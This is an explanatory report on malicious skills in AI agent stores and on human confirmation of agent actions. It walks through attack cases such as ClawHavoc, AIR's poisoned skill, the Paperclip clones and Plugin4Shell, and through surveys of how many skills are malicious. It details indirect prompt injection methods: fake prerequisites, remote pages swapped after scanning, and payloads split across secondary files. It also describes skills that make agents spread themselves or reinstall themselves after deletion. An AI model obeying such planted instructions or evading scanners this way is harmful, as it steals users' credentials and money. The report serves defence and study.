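# Malicious skills in AI agent stores and human confirmation of sensitive agent actions

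## How agent skills work and where a user's consent enters

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as reading files, running commands or sending email. Agent skills are installable packages of written instructions, often with small programs attached, for doing a particular job. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard two months later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts several dozen products that have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex.

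Anyone can write a skill, and public sites let strangers publish skills for others to find and install. These sites, such as ClawHub, SkillsMP and skills.sh, are called stores, registries, hubs or marketplaces. Some authors build skills to steal data or money, or to take control of the machine that runs them. In the ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026, attackers spread hundreds of such skills through ClawHub. To limit the damage, a person can approve sensitive actions before the agent takes them, and the agent can be given only the permissions its task needs. How well approval protects the user depends heavily on when the person is asked and what they are asked to approve.

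### A skill that summarises a spreadsheet

A harmless skill might be called spreadsheet-summary. It is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. That file starts with a short header containing the skill's name and a description, which might say that the skill summarises CSV and Excel files and should be used whenever someone asks for an overview of one. The rest of the file is instructions in ordinary prose for the agent to open the spreadsheet, run a script from the skill's subfolder to calculate totals and averages, and write a paragraph about the result.

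The format includes little else. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the text of the open standard, limits the name to 64 characters and the description to 1,024, and does not restrict the form of the instructions. Willison (2025), writing on his blog the day after the standard came out, liked how small it was and also called it "heavily under-specified".

This looseness is a security risk because, as Li and colleagues point out, no mechanism checks the instructions against the description. A skill's header can describe a summary while the text beneath it contains instructions for something else. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a CSV-summary skill much like the one above. Its last step has the agent send the user's file to an outside address under the pretext of validating it. Because the harm comes from the instructions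 and requires no malicious code, a scanner that looked only at scripts would find nothing.

### How an agent loads a skill

Skills load in stages, mainly to save space in the model's context, which is the text it can consider at once. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes these stages using a PDF skill, and the spreadsheet skill would load the same way.

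When a session starts, the agent program puts the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any user message. *How to add skills support to your agent*, Agent Skills' guide for makers of agent software, estimates that this takes 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. The full instructions stay on disk, but the name and description still put a stranger's words among the model's own instructions. Nesbitt (2026), in *skills registry threat models*, notes that this is true even of a skill the user installed once and forgot.

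Suppose the user then asks what is in a budget file. The model compares the request with the skill descriptions it has and, if one matches, reads that skill's full SKILL.md. The model judges the match from a description that the skill's author wrote. Makers of agent software can ask for the user's consent at this point, but the Agent Skills guide lists this as a possible benefit of one design and does not require it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an author can mark a skill so that the model cannot start it unprompted. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* recommends this for jobs with side effects, such as deploying software or sending a message.

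Next the agent runs the script. Usually only the script's output enters the model's context, not its code. Anthropic's reason is efficiency, since a program can sort a list with far less computation than a model needs to generate the sorted list token by token. The drawback, according to Li and colleagues, is that the agent "sees a result without seeing what produced it". From the spreadsheet script, the model would receive a total and an average, but nothing to show whether the script had also looked through another folder.

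The script's access depends on where it runs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically gives it the full privileges of the user's own account, with little scrutiny. This applies to agents running on a personal computer. Li and colleagues observe that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) on Anthropic's developer service but with full local privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code has since gained optional file and network isolation.

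A script cannot ask the user a question, because agents run commands in a mode that accepts no typed answers. A script that waits for one hangs. The Agent Skills documentation suggests that scripts for destructive work offer a trial run and require an explicit confirmation flag, but the agent supplies that flag. For a person to decide, the agent program that runs the script has to pause and ask.

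### Skills beside older kinds of extension

Software has had extensions written by strangers for decades, and skills resemble several kinds. The most similar is the MCP server, an outside tool service that an agent calls through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these kinds of extension, and part of its comparison appears below. In it, npm is a large store of JavaScript code packages, and autonomy means, roughly, how much happens without a person choosing each step.

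| Extension | Code execution | Vetting | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extensions | Sandboxed | Moderate | None |
| npm packages | Full | Minimal | None |
| MCP servers | Full | Minimal | Varies |
| Agent skills | Full | Minimal | High |

A couple of these entries are oversimplified. An MCP server may run on the user's machine with the user's access, or on a remote computer, where its code cannot access the user's local files. An MCP server also offers defined operations with named inputs, whereas a skill offers free-form prose. On vetting, Liu, Wang and colleagues gathered their data in December 2025. By November 2026, Yang and colleagues found ClawHub and skills.sh using scanners, programs that inspect a skill and judge whether it is safe to install. SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files, still had none.

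Nesbitt argues that a skill is more dangerous than a package. Installing a skill can pull in packages from several package registries, so it inherits all their known dangers. The skill's text then becomes part of the model's instructions, which a package's code never does.

ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, had a tighter design than skills. They ran on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations in a declared list, and were reviewed before publication. Li and colleagues attribute their failure to low adoption, because writing a plugin required knowing how to program and plugins could not express long procedures. Skills solved both problems by removing the plugins' constraints.

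### Who or what makes a skill dangerous

Liu, Wang and colleagues distinguish three sources of danger. A malicious author intends harm from the skill's first version. A supply-chain attacker takes over a legitimate skill, for example by hijacking its author's account or repository, and so inherits its existing users. A careless developer means no harm but requests too much access or writes insecure code.

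A developer's intent affects both how to read the statistics and which safeguards help. Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged 26.1% of skills for at least one vulnerability but couldn't separate malice from negligence, while Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed deliberate abuse in 157 of 98,380 skills. Reading a skill closely before installing it may expose a malicious author, but it doesn't help against somebody who takes over the skill a month later. Asking the user a clear question before a deletion ought to work best when the developer was careless, because a careless developer hides nothing.

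An attack can also come through a skill whose author is honest, competent and still in control of it. NIST, the US standards agency, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. For example, someone could put an instruction in a cell of the budget file, and the agent would read it when the spreadsheet skill opened the file.

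The weakness is that current agents generally combine trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, as NIST explains in its account of agent hijacking. Li and colleagues contrast a language model's single channel with a well-built database query, which sends the command and the values through separate channels so that a value can never turn into a command.

An agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill file. The file's text enters the agent's context with the same authority as the system prompt, and nothing marks it as untrusted. A rule such as "ignore instructions found in data" therefore gives little protection against a malicious SKILL.md.

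### From publication to harm

The user has no part in publication. Only the store can refuse a skill at that stage, if it checks at all.

A user may choose a skill by searching the store, reading the description and perhaps looking at the download count. Nesbitt notes that an agent can also call a store's search and install functions as ordinary tools, without going through the user. In that case the user may never have seen the description.

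A user's clearest chance to refuse a skill is at installation. Anthropic advises people to install skills from trusted sources and, for anything less trusted, to read all the bundled files, especially scripts, outside code and instructions to contact external sites. That is a lot of work for someone who only wants help with a simple task, such as summarising a spreadsheet. Skills can also arrive without a store, inside a software project that the user downloads. The usual safeguard is then a dialog asking whether to trust the project folder. Nesbitt considers this safeguard weak because people click through the dialog by reflex, though he offers no measurements.

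Skills usually load without any notice to the user. Some agent programs run commands from a skill before the model receives any input, so a user who expects to approve each tool call would miss these commands.

The program may pause for confirmation, which means a person must approve a specific action before the agent carries it out. This is the person's last chance to prevent the harm by refusing.

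Automatic updates to installed skills are common, according to Nesbitt, and they usually install the new version without asking the user again, even when it requests passwords or keys that the old one did not. Removing a bad skill from the store does not remove the copies already installed.

### The consent gap

People who install a skill approve what they believe it does, but it may be able to do much more. Researchers call this difference the consent gap. Li and colleagues express it using two sets, where *A* is all the actions open to the agent and *D* is the actions the skill declares. The user consents to *D*, but the installation grants *A*, so the gap is *A* \ *D*, the actions in *A* that are not in *D*. For the spreadsheet skill, *D* is reading a file and running one script, while *A* might also include emptying the documents folder and emailing its contents.

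In their analysis, three features of the approval widen the gap. It persists into every later session, and it covers harmless and irreversible actions alike. It also remains valid after the skill changes, because it attaches to the skill's identity and not to the version the user saw.

This is the worst case, which the formula overstates for some products. Claude Code in its Manual mode still asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so installing a skill there does not give it all of *A*. Nesbitt's description, that a skill inherits whatever the user has already approved in the session, is closer to practice. The gap is therefore much wider for someone who has approved broad access than for someone who approves commands one at a time.

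The standard includes an optional list of "allowed tools" in the SKILL.md header. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code this list lets the skill use those tools without asking the user for permission during the turn that starts it, but does not restrict the use of other tools. The company warns that a skill "can grant itself broad tool access" this way. The permission lapses with the user's next message, although the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. Other programs treat the field differently, and Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's own toolkit for building agents does not read it.

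Least privilege would close the gap. NIST defines it as restricting access to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks", so the spreadsheet skill would get one file, one script and no network access. But no skill has to declare what it needs in a binding form, so neither the user nor an auditing program can tell whether its restrictions are too tight or too loose.

### Approving an installation, a plan or an action

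Approval of an installation covers an open-ended series of future actions, and the person gives it knowing the least.

Approval of a plan comes later and is better informed. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent explores the files and proposes what to do, and the program blocks edits until the user accepts. The user can judge the purpose of the work as a whole, which is rarely clear from a single command. But the agent's actions may differ from the plan, and the agent may already have read a malicious skill before writing it.

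Approval of a single action is the most concrete form of consent. Claude Code's prompt for a command shows the command, a short description, and options to allow it, allow it and not be asked again, or refuse. For many commands, "don't ask again" saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project, so one click can grant a standing permission. Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. Except for the allowed-tools header, text in a skill's instructions can influence what the model attempts without changing what the program permits.

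Even with this kind of approval, a prompt to run the spreadsheet script would show the command that starts it but not what the script does afterwards. Prompts also interrupt the user. The Agent Skills guide advises agent makers to let agents read skill folders without asking, because otherwise every bundled file would trigger a dialog. Liu, Wang and colleagues write that people tire of prompts while the agent works, which is usually called approval fatigue.

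Partly to reduce that fatigue, Anthropic offers automatic review, in which a second model checks proposed actions and allows or blocks them in the user's place. Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now normally start in this mode, and users who want to approve each action themselves have to switch it off.

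## Reported attacks through skill and plugin stores

Reports of harmful skills began within weeks of the format's release in October 2025. They cover both criminal campaigns and demonstrations in which security researchers built a harmful skill to show what one could do.

### The Cato ransomware demonstration, December 2025

One of the earliest reports came from Inga Cherny, a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks. She took a skill that Anthropic had published for making animated GIFs and added a short function that looked like a finishing step for the image but downloaded and ran a second program. Cherny (2025), in *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, reports that the second program was MedusaLocker, a working strain of ransomware, and that it encrypted files in a closed test environment.

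No user lost anything, and no store carried the altered skill. Cherny was warning about attacks that could follow, since anyone can download a public skill, change it and share it again as a productivity tool. Making the change takes little expertise. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), she asked Claude Code itself where in the skill to put it.

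In Cherny's test, Claude's strictest mode showed the user the skill's main script and asked for approval before running it. The script looked safe because it didn't contain the ransomware. The program that arrived later ran under the same approval, without another prompt, which Cherny called a consent gap. She also writes that an approved skill keeps lasting permission to change files and open connections. That is true of a script once it is running, but less true of further commands that the agent proposes in Claude Code's Manual mode.

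Cherny reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October. The company replied that skills are meant to run code and that users see a warning first. It added, "It is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills." That standard is hard to meet, because someone who read every line of the altered skill would have found a plausible-looking download and no ransomware.

### ClawHavoc, January and February 2026

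Less than two months later, criminals were using skills to target users of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and chat accounts. OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and ClawHub is its store for skills by outside authors (The Hacker News, 2026). According to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there.

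Secure Blink dates the first uploads, at least 14 of them, to 27–29 January. By 1 February there were more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub. The security company Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw bot called Alex helped with the audit, and Koi published the findings in the bot's voice.

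Most of the malicious skills were disguised as tools that people with money at stake might want. The largest group, 111 skills, promised help with cryptocurrency wallets and trading. Another 57 offered to summarise or download YouTube videos, 34 posed as trading bots for the prediction market Polymarket, and 17 claimed to connect the assistant to Gmail and other Google services. A further 29 had names that were misspellings or near-copies of ClawHub's own, which could catch users who mistyped it.

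The attack was in the setup instructions. Each skill's documentation looked professional, but its prerequisites section told the user to install another program before the skill would work. On Windows, that program could record keystrokes. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions, documents, the keys that developers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

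Six skills that Koi found outside the campaign used other methods. Two searched Polymarket as advertised, but an ordinary search also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. A weather tool sent out a copy of the assistant's configuration file, which holds access keys. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-checking service, described a skill that presented itself as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents and contained instructions for each agent to spread it.

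Whether confirmation could have stopped ClawHavoc depends on whether the user or the agent followed the setup instructions. Koi describes users following them. When a user pastes the command into their own terminal, the agent is not involved in that step, so no confirmation prompt appears. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes similar instructions as addressed to the agent. In that case, a prompt could have appeared before the installer ran.

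Koi gives no number of victims, and the closest measure of reach is a download count from a vendor's blog post. SkillShield's *Anatomy of a Malicious Skill* (2026) counts 386 fake cryptocurrency skills with just over 7,000 downloads in total, or about 18 each, and some of those downloads probably came from people investigating the store. At least one malicious skill had far more downloads. Jason Meller found on 2 February that the most-downloaded skill on ClawHub delivered malware, according to SkillShield's *We Scanned 1,676 Skills Before the Meller Report* (2026).

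### How many malicious skills ClawHub held

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub in February 2026 range from 76 to 1,184. Besides Koi's two figures, they include one from Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk (2026, *Technical Report*) and one from the security company Antiy, reported by VPNCentral.

| Date | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 341 | Skills that Koi judged malicious, out of all 2,857 in the store |
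| 5 February | 76 | Skills in which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed a malicious payload by hand, out of 3,984 |
| 5 February | 1,184 | Packages linked to 12 publisher accounts, as reported by VPNCentral |
| 16 February | 824 | Skills that Koi judged malicious once the store had passed 10,700 |

The counts of 341, 824 and 1,184 differ in date and scope, so they don't show the growth of a single campaign. The 1,184 count is eleven days older than the 824 and starts from publisher accounts rather than a sweep of the store. One account was responsible for 677 of those packages. Koi's 824 includes every malicious skill the company had found by then, including some outside ClawHavoc. Between the 341 and 824 counts, the store nearly quadrupled in size, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to under 8% even though the number of malicious skills more than doubled.

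These figures also count uploads, and many uploads were near-copies. Snyk says its total counts a malicious skill again each time someone republishes it under a new name or author. Koi's list includes dozens of skills whose names are identical except for a few random characters at the end. The 335 ClawHavoc skills are better understood as parts of one attack than as separate attacks.

### ClawHub adopts scanning, and five skills get through

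ClawHub's first response was a feature that let users report suspicious skills, which OpenClaw's creator added on 2 or 3 February, according to Secure Blink. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their findings on 5 February, at least eight of the malicious skills they had confirmed were still available in the store.

ClawHub then began checking skills automatically with VirusTotal and its own tool, ClawScan, and blocked downloads of those that were flagged. On 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills too. The store publishes the results, which can give more detail than a pass or a fail. For example, ClawHub's *Brand Intelligence*, the audit page for a plugin that looks up company brands, reports no hidden behaviour but warns that the plugin sends the names a user looks up to an outside service.

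Unit 42 studied the store from February to May 2026, with VirusTotal and ClawScan in place, and found five harmful skills that neither had blocked. Two appeared on 17 May as assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets. They used the ClawHavoc method almost unchanged, with a false prerequisite that led to password-stealing malware, but the malware and its server were new. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other, although more than 300 skills had used the same kind of lure in February.

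A third skill, omnicogg, delivered Atomic Stealer from a server that the earlier campaigns had used. The security company JFrog had described the skill publicly in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, and VirusTotal rated it clean. The server was still in use more than three months after researchers first exposed it.

The remaining two made money without installing malware. One, money-radar, presented itself as an adviser on foreign brokerages, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question. Each product had a link that paid the publisher a commission, and the agent was told always to use those links. The publisher could change the list at any time. Users would have seen what looked like impartial advice from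 their own assistant, and would have been asked to approve at most a routine web request.

The other skill, letssendit, drew agents into a scheme to launch a cryptocurrency token. Each agent with the skill paid into a wallet that the operator controlled. The operator bought the token at its lowest price before giving any to the agents, then launched it publicly. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' activity for real demand, and the operator could sell to them and leave them with the losses. The people most exposed may therefore never have installed a skill. Unit 42 doesn't say how many agents took part or how much anyone lost.

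Confirmation before payment might not have stopped this either. Someone who had installed letssendit to join token launches would have seen a request to send money to a token launch, as they expected. The deception was about who would profit, which a payment prompt doesn't normally show.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

### AIR's test skill, June 2026

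The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR, a security startup, tested the same weakness on the public. AIR presented its skill, brand-landingpage, as a way for people without technical training to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. It submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills that had around 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted the skill within days, so it appeared under stars that users had given the collection before the skill was added. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

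The skill's instructions were to set up Stitch by following the steps at a web address that AIR owned. At first, the address led to Google's real documentation. Every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill safe, including tools from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

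The installed files hadn't changed, so scanning them again on the day of the switch would have given the same result as the first scan. The harmful instructions were on a web page that the scanners didn't read. Researchers use the term "poisoned skill" for a skill that becomes harmful through a later change to its files or to content it loads. This attack was also an indirect prompt injection, and an easy one, because the skill had already told the agent to trust the page. Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that load outside content for this reason.

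AIR says that about 26,000 agents sent back an email address, some of them from corporate accounts. This is a better measure than a download counter because each reply came from an agent that had read the new page and run the script. But only AIR has seen the replies. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* notes that nobody has independently confirmed the figure and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September, describes the result more dramatically, saying that the company "seized control of over 26,000 agents", although it only collected email addresses. It could probably have done more, within each agent's permissions.

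Unlike Cherny's demonstration, this one ran on the agents of people who hadn't agreed to take part. Neither The Hacker News nor The Next Web reports what the owners of the GitHub collection did afterwards.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious, July 2026

A criminal was using a similar delay within weeks. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a campaign on skills.sh, a store run by the software company Vercel, to the GitHub account karli-paperclip. On 2 July the account's owner registered a web address and an organisation name almost identical to those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied all of its public code, including its skills.

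The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were harmless at first. One already showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to seven places in the copy, instructing agents to download and run a program. The program searched the computer for login keys, cloud passwords, database credentials and the settings of other AI tools, and sent them to the attacker. That day the skills reached number eight on the store's trending list.

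The attacker exploited the way skills load in stages. The main skill files still described Paperclip's normal tasks, and an agent would open the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some of the skills contained no harmful instructions but sent the agent to another skill that led to the guide, so a person who read only the SKILL.md of such a skill would have found nothing wrong.

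Zenity Labs noticed the skills on 1 August while running a large batch of them in test environments, where it watched the malware collect credentials. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and the code within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Copies may remain in other projects and on users' computers.

By then the install counters for the whole family added up to more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people that represents. The counters record installs, not users, so a person who installed several of the related skills is counted several times. Some of the installs also date from before 11 July. An install after that date gave the attacker nothing unless the agent followed the guide or ran the altered software. TechRadar describes the 1.7 million as downloads, though its headline refers to victims (*Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*).

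The same attacker also published the malware twice as a package on PyPI, the main public store for Python code, on 13 and 20 July. Outside researchers identified the first package in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the skills kept trending for three weeks. The two stores held different files, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that far fewer people were checking skills than packages, or that those checking skills had worse tools. Downloads of both PyPI packages continued until 26 July, so quick detection didn't end the exposure there.

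In a press release for the Black Hat security conference, Zenity (2026) says it found dozens of other malicious skills. More than 30% of the dangerous ones used Claude Code or OpenClaw to download and run the attacker's files. One directed the agent to change its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Another replaced Anthropic's tool for creating skills without notifying the user. One skill stayed undetected for several months, passed 250,000 installs and became one of the 150 most popular in its store.

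### Plugin4Shell, September 2026

The usual defence against a later change is pinning. A marketplace records the fingerprint of the exact add-on version it reviewed, and users' agents install only the version that matches. On 17 September 2026, three AIR researchers disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) had not been enforcing pinning for plugins, the add-ons that users install from marketplaces.

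According to AIR Security, each agent requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that it had received that version. Someone who controlled the repository that stored a plugin's code could therefore supply different code while the agent reported a normal install. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless installed plugin without any action by the user. A confirmation at installation would have come too early to prevent this, and even a user who read the reviewed code carefully would not have seen the code the attacker supplied.

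The marketplaces couldn't fully fix this flaw, because the agent itself should have made the missing check. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes how the agents' makers responded. AIR reported the flaw in June, and Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed it by the time of the disclosure. Microsoft had not yet released a fix for GitHub Copilot. Google retired Gemini CLI without fixing the flaw and pointed users to a newer product, Antigravity.

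The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline is an estimate of how many agents had the flaw. AIR built working attacks that show the weakness is serious, but its announcement is not evidence of millions of break-ins. An attacker would first have needed control of a plugin's repository. AIR argues that this is easier than it sounds and says that 925 skills already in use were open to takeover in this way, or had been taken over, affecting 134,000 agents by its own count.

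A skill can also cause harm even if nobody wrote or altered it to do so. Later in September, *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Manifold Security had found 349 skills containing placeholder web addresses that now led to scams. Programmers make up such addresses to use as examples in documentation.

### Installs, victims and the finders' interests

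The reports leave little doubt that criminals use skills to steal. Researchers took the malware apart, traced it to working servers and watched it collect credentials on test machines. They also documented the attack routes in detail. Several attacks kept the harmful part in a separate download, a web page or a secondary document, outside the file that a user or scanner was likely to check.

There is much less evidence of what happened to particular people. None of those who found the criminal campaigns identifies a victim or totals the losses. It is reasonable to infer that some users lost data or money, given the downloads and the fact that attackers kept returning to the same lure for months. Reports from the victim's side give more detail. Trent describes one by the security company Mandiant, about an attack on a software provider that did not involve a skill. An attacker hijacked a session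 with an AI coding assistant, which recommended a poisoned Python package. The package stole the company's credentials, and a self-spreading program then reached about 100 of its internal code repositories.

Nearly everyone who reported these problems also had something to sell. Koi ended its ClawHavoc report by promoting its own products, which Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, now lists among its own. Zenity, which sells agent security to businesses, released its findings together with a new, free scanning service. AIR, which makes a security filter for AI agents, announced its funding (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*) two weeks before it disclosed Plugin4Shell.

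OpenClaw deleted the skills that Unit 42 reported, Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip copies, and Anthropic and OpenAI changed their products after AIR's warning. These companies had no obvious reason to act on invented threats, so their responses support the existence of the skills and the flaw. The responses don't confirm the numbers in the headlines, and no outside source has confirmed AIR's figure of 26,000 agents.

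Case reports are a poor guide to how common malicious skills are. Researchers can only report the skills they catch, and they have more reason to publicise one with 250,000 installs than one with none. Koi's first audit partly avoids this problem because it covered every skill in the store. But it describes only one store in the middle of an attack, and it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would have come across one of the 341 malicious skills.

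## Surveys of the stores: how many skills are malicious

Koi's audit put the malicious share of ClawHub at about 12% during the ClawHavoc attack. Other published shares range from about 0.1% to nearly half, mostly because the surveys count different things. The figures near half include any skill that triggered a warning from at least one scanner. Those between 13% and 37% include skills with some weakness, which may be just careless programming. Apart from Koi's audit, surveys in which researchers checked suspicious skills one by one for intent to harm found shares below 2%, and below 0.3% in the largest collections.

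### Warnings on nearly half of a store

The highest figures come from the stores' own scanners. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three stores, ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, and looked up the scan results that the stores publish. As of March 2026, the scanners had marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory.

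Much of the difference depends on the choice of scanner. OpenClaw's scanner flagged 41.9% of ClawHub's skills, while Cisco's flagged 16.7%. When five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh, at least one flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. Counting a skill as suspicious whenever any scanner flags it includes every scanner's false alarms in the total.

The warnings have not become rarer. In autumn 2026, Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's audit results for about 84,000 skills. NVIDIA's scanner marked 45.8% of them as not recommended for installation. Tencent's scanner, which the store also uses, reported a high-risk finding for 28.0%.

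Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many flagged skills would look innocent beside the rest of the project they belong to. A skill for deploying a company's software, for example, may legitimately need to handle passwords. They took the cases that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 classifier had rated as risky, which gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a code repository. They drew 3,000 of these pairs at random and could copy the repository for 2,887. After a model compared each skill with the project's documentation and a sample of its code, only 15 pairs still looked suspicious.

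That is 0.52% of the pairs, which include only cases that two scanners had already flagged. The pairs also exclude ClawHub, where researchers had found most of the malware, because its skills have no linked repository to compare. The figure is therefore not the share of all skills that are suspicious, though the paper's abstract can easily leave that impression.

The test could also miss an attacker who copies an honest project, because a pair stayed on the suspicious list only if the repository itself looked bad. The Paperclip clones of July 2026, for example, included all of the real project's public code. As a check, two researchers inspected 18 flagged repositories and found all of them benign, but a sample that small is compatible with a malicious share of up to about 15%. The study is good evidence that most flagged skills come from ordinary projects, but much weaker evidence of how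 many skills are malicious.

### Weaknesses in 31,132 skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues found that 26.1% of skills contain a vulnerability, a figure that several later papers repeat. They collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills that had been deleted.

They counted three things as vulnerabilities, which their tools could not reliably tell apart: code meant to harm the user, insecure code that an outsider could exploit, and patterns that could cause harm whatever the author intended, such as very broad access to files. A rule-based scanner and a set of language-model filters picked out 12,847 candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then classified 8,126 of them as vulnerable.

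The researchers had given each of 14 patterns a fixed severity, and a skill took the severity of its worst pattern:

- 12.8% of all skills had only low-severity patterns, such as relying on outside code without fixing its version, or asking for more access than the job needs.
- 8.1% reached medium severity, for example by sending data to an outside address or running commands with administrator rights.
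- 5.2% had a high-severity pattern, such as hidden instructions, disguised code, the collection of passwords and keys, or a script downloaded and run from the internet.

Liu, Wang and colleagues write that the high-severity patterns strongly suggest malicious intent. That seems too strong, since plenty of legitimate software installs itself by downloading and running a script. Their own manual review of the 87 riskiest skills also supports a weaker claim. They found clear signs of malice in 23, while the rest behaved dangerously but could have been careless work. Those 23 skills are 0.07% of the sample, so the study yields 26.1%, 5.2% or 0.07%, depending on the question. The 0.07% is a minimum, because more than 1,500 other high-severity skills did not get the same review.

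The detector flagged 67.4% of security-testing tools, a higher share than in any other category. But a tool that tests a network's defences has to look for passwords and sensitive files, so a scan for weaknesses can mislead. The researchers read 60 of the flagged tools and found that about two-thirds behaved as legitimate security-testing tools do.

The 26.1% figure is a reasonably accurate measure of weaknesses. In a check against 200 skills that two experts had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the detector's positive results were correct, and the researchers estimate the true share at between 23% and 30%. Skills with bundled scripts were more often vulnerable (40.6%) than skills made only of instructions (24.2%). Recent updates made no measurable difference, so users can't assume that an actively updated skill is safe.

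### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, then ran the suspicious skills to try to tell malicious ones from carelessly written ones. They called a skill malicious if it did something harmful, such as stealing credentials, running remote code or manipulating the agent, and if the way it was written pointed to deliberate abuse rather than a bug. They sampled skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026.

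| Stage | Skills left | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the two stores | 98,380 | 100% |
| Text or code matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Showed a warning sign when run | 762 | 0.77% |
| Two researchers judged the skill malicious | 157 | 0.16% |

The team ran each of the 4,287 skills in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, and recorded which files it opened and where it sent data. A skill that sent a fake key to an outside server, for example, went on to manual review. Most of the 605 skills dropped at the last stage were legitimate tools that do sensitive work, such as password managers.

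The team describes 157 as a lower bound. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. Two researchers read 413 of the rejected candidates to see what the test runs had missed, and found that 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If the sample is typical, that adds about 80 malicious skills to the 157.

Another 93.2% of the rejected candidates contained code waiting for a trigger that hadn't occurred within the minute. Harmless programs also contain a lot of such code, so it is very unlikely that all of these skills were malicious. If they were, the malicious share would rise to about 4%. The study doesn't show how many of these skills were dangerous.

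One actor published 85 (54.1%) of the 157 confirmed malicious skills. Each posed as a connector for a different well-known brand, and the brands came from 15 industries. The skills shared 26 identical lines, including a promise to keep the user's credentials private, but their setup downloaded and ran an external script. Without this actor, the share of skills confirmed as malicious falls from 0.16% to 0.07%.

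### A second opinion on the 157

In November 2026 Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills and agreed that 95 were malicious. They judged each skill by its author's intent and the harm it could do. They called a skill malicious only if its author had designed it to compromise the user, and suspicious if they couldn't determine the intent, for example because it contained unexplained disguised code. They classed a skill with a legitimate purpose but harmful behaviour as risky, and one with neither bad intent nor identified harm as benign.

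Of the 157 skills confirmed as malicious, 34 were reclassified as benign and 28 as risky or suspicious. That leaves 95, which lowers the confirmed share of the 98,380 skills to about 0.10%.

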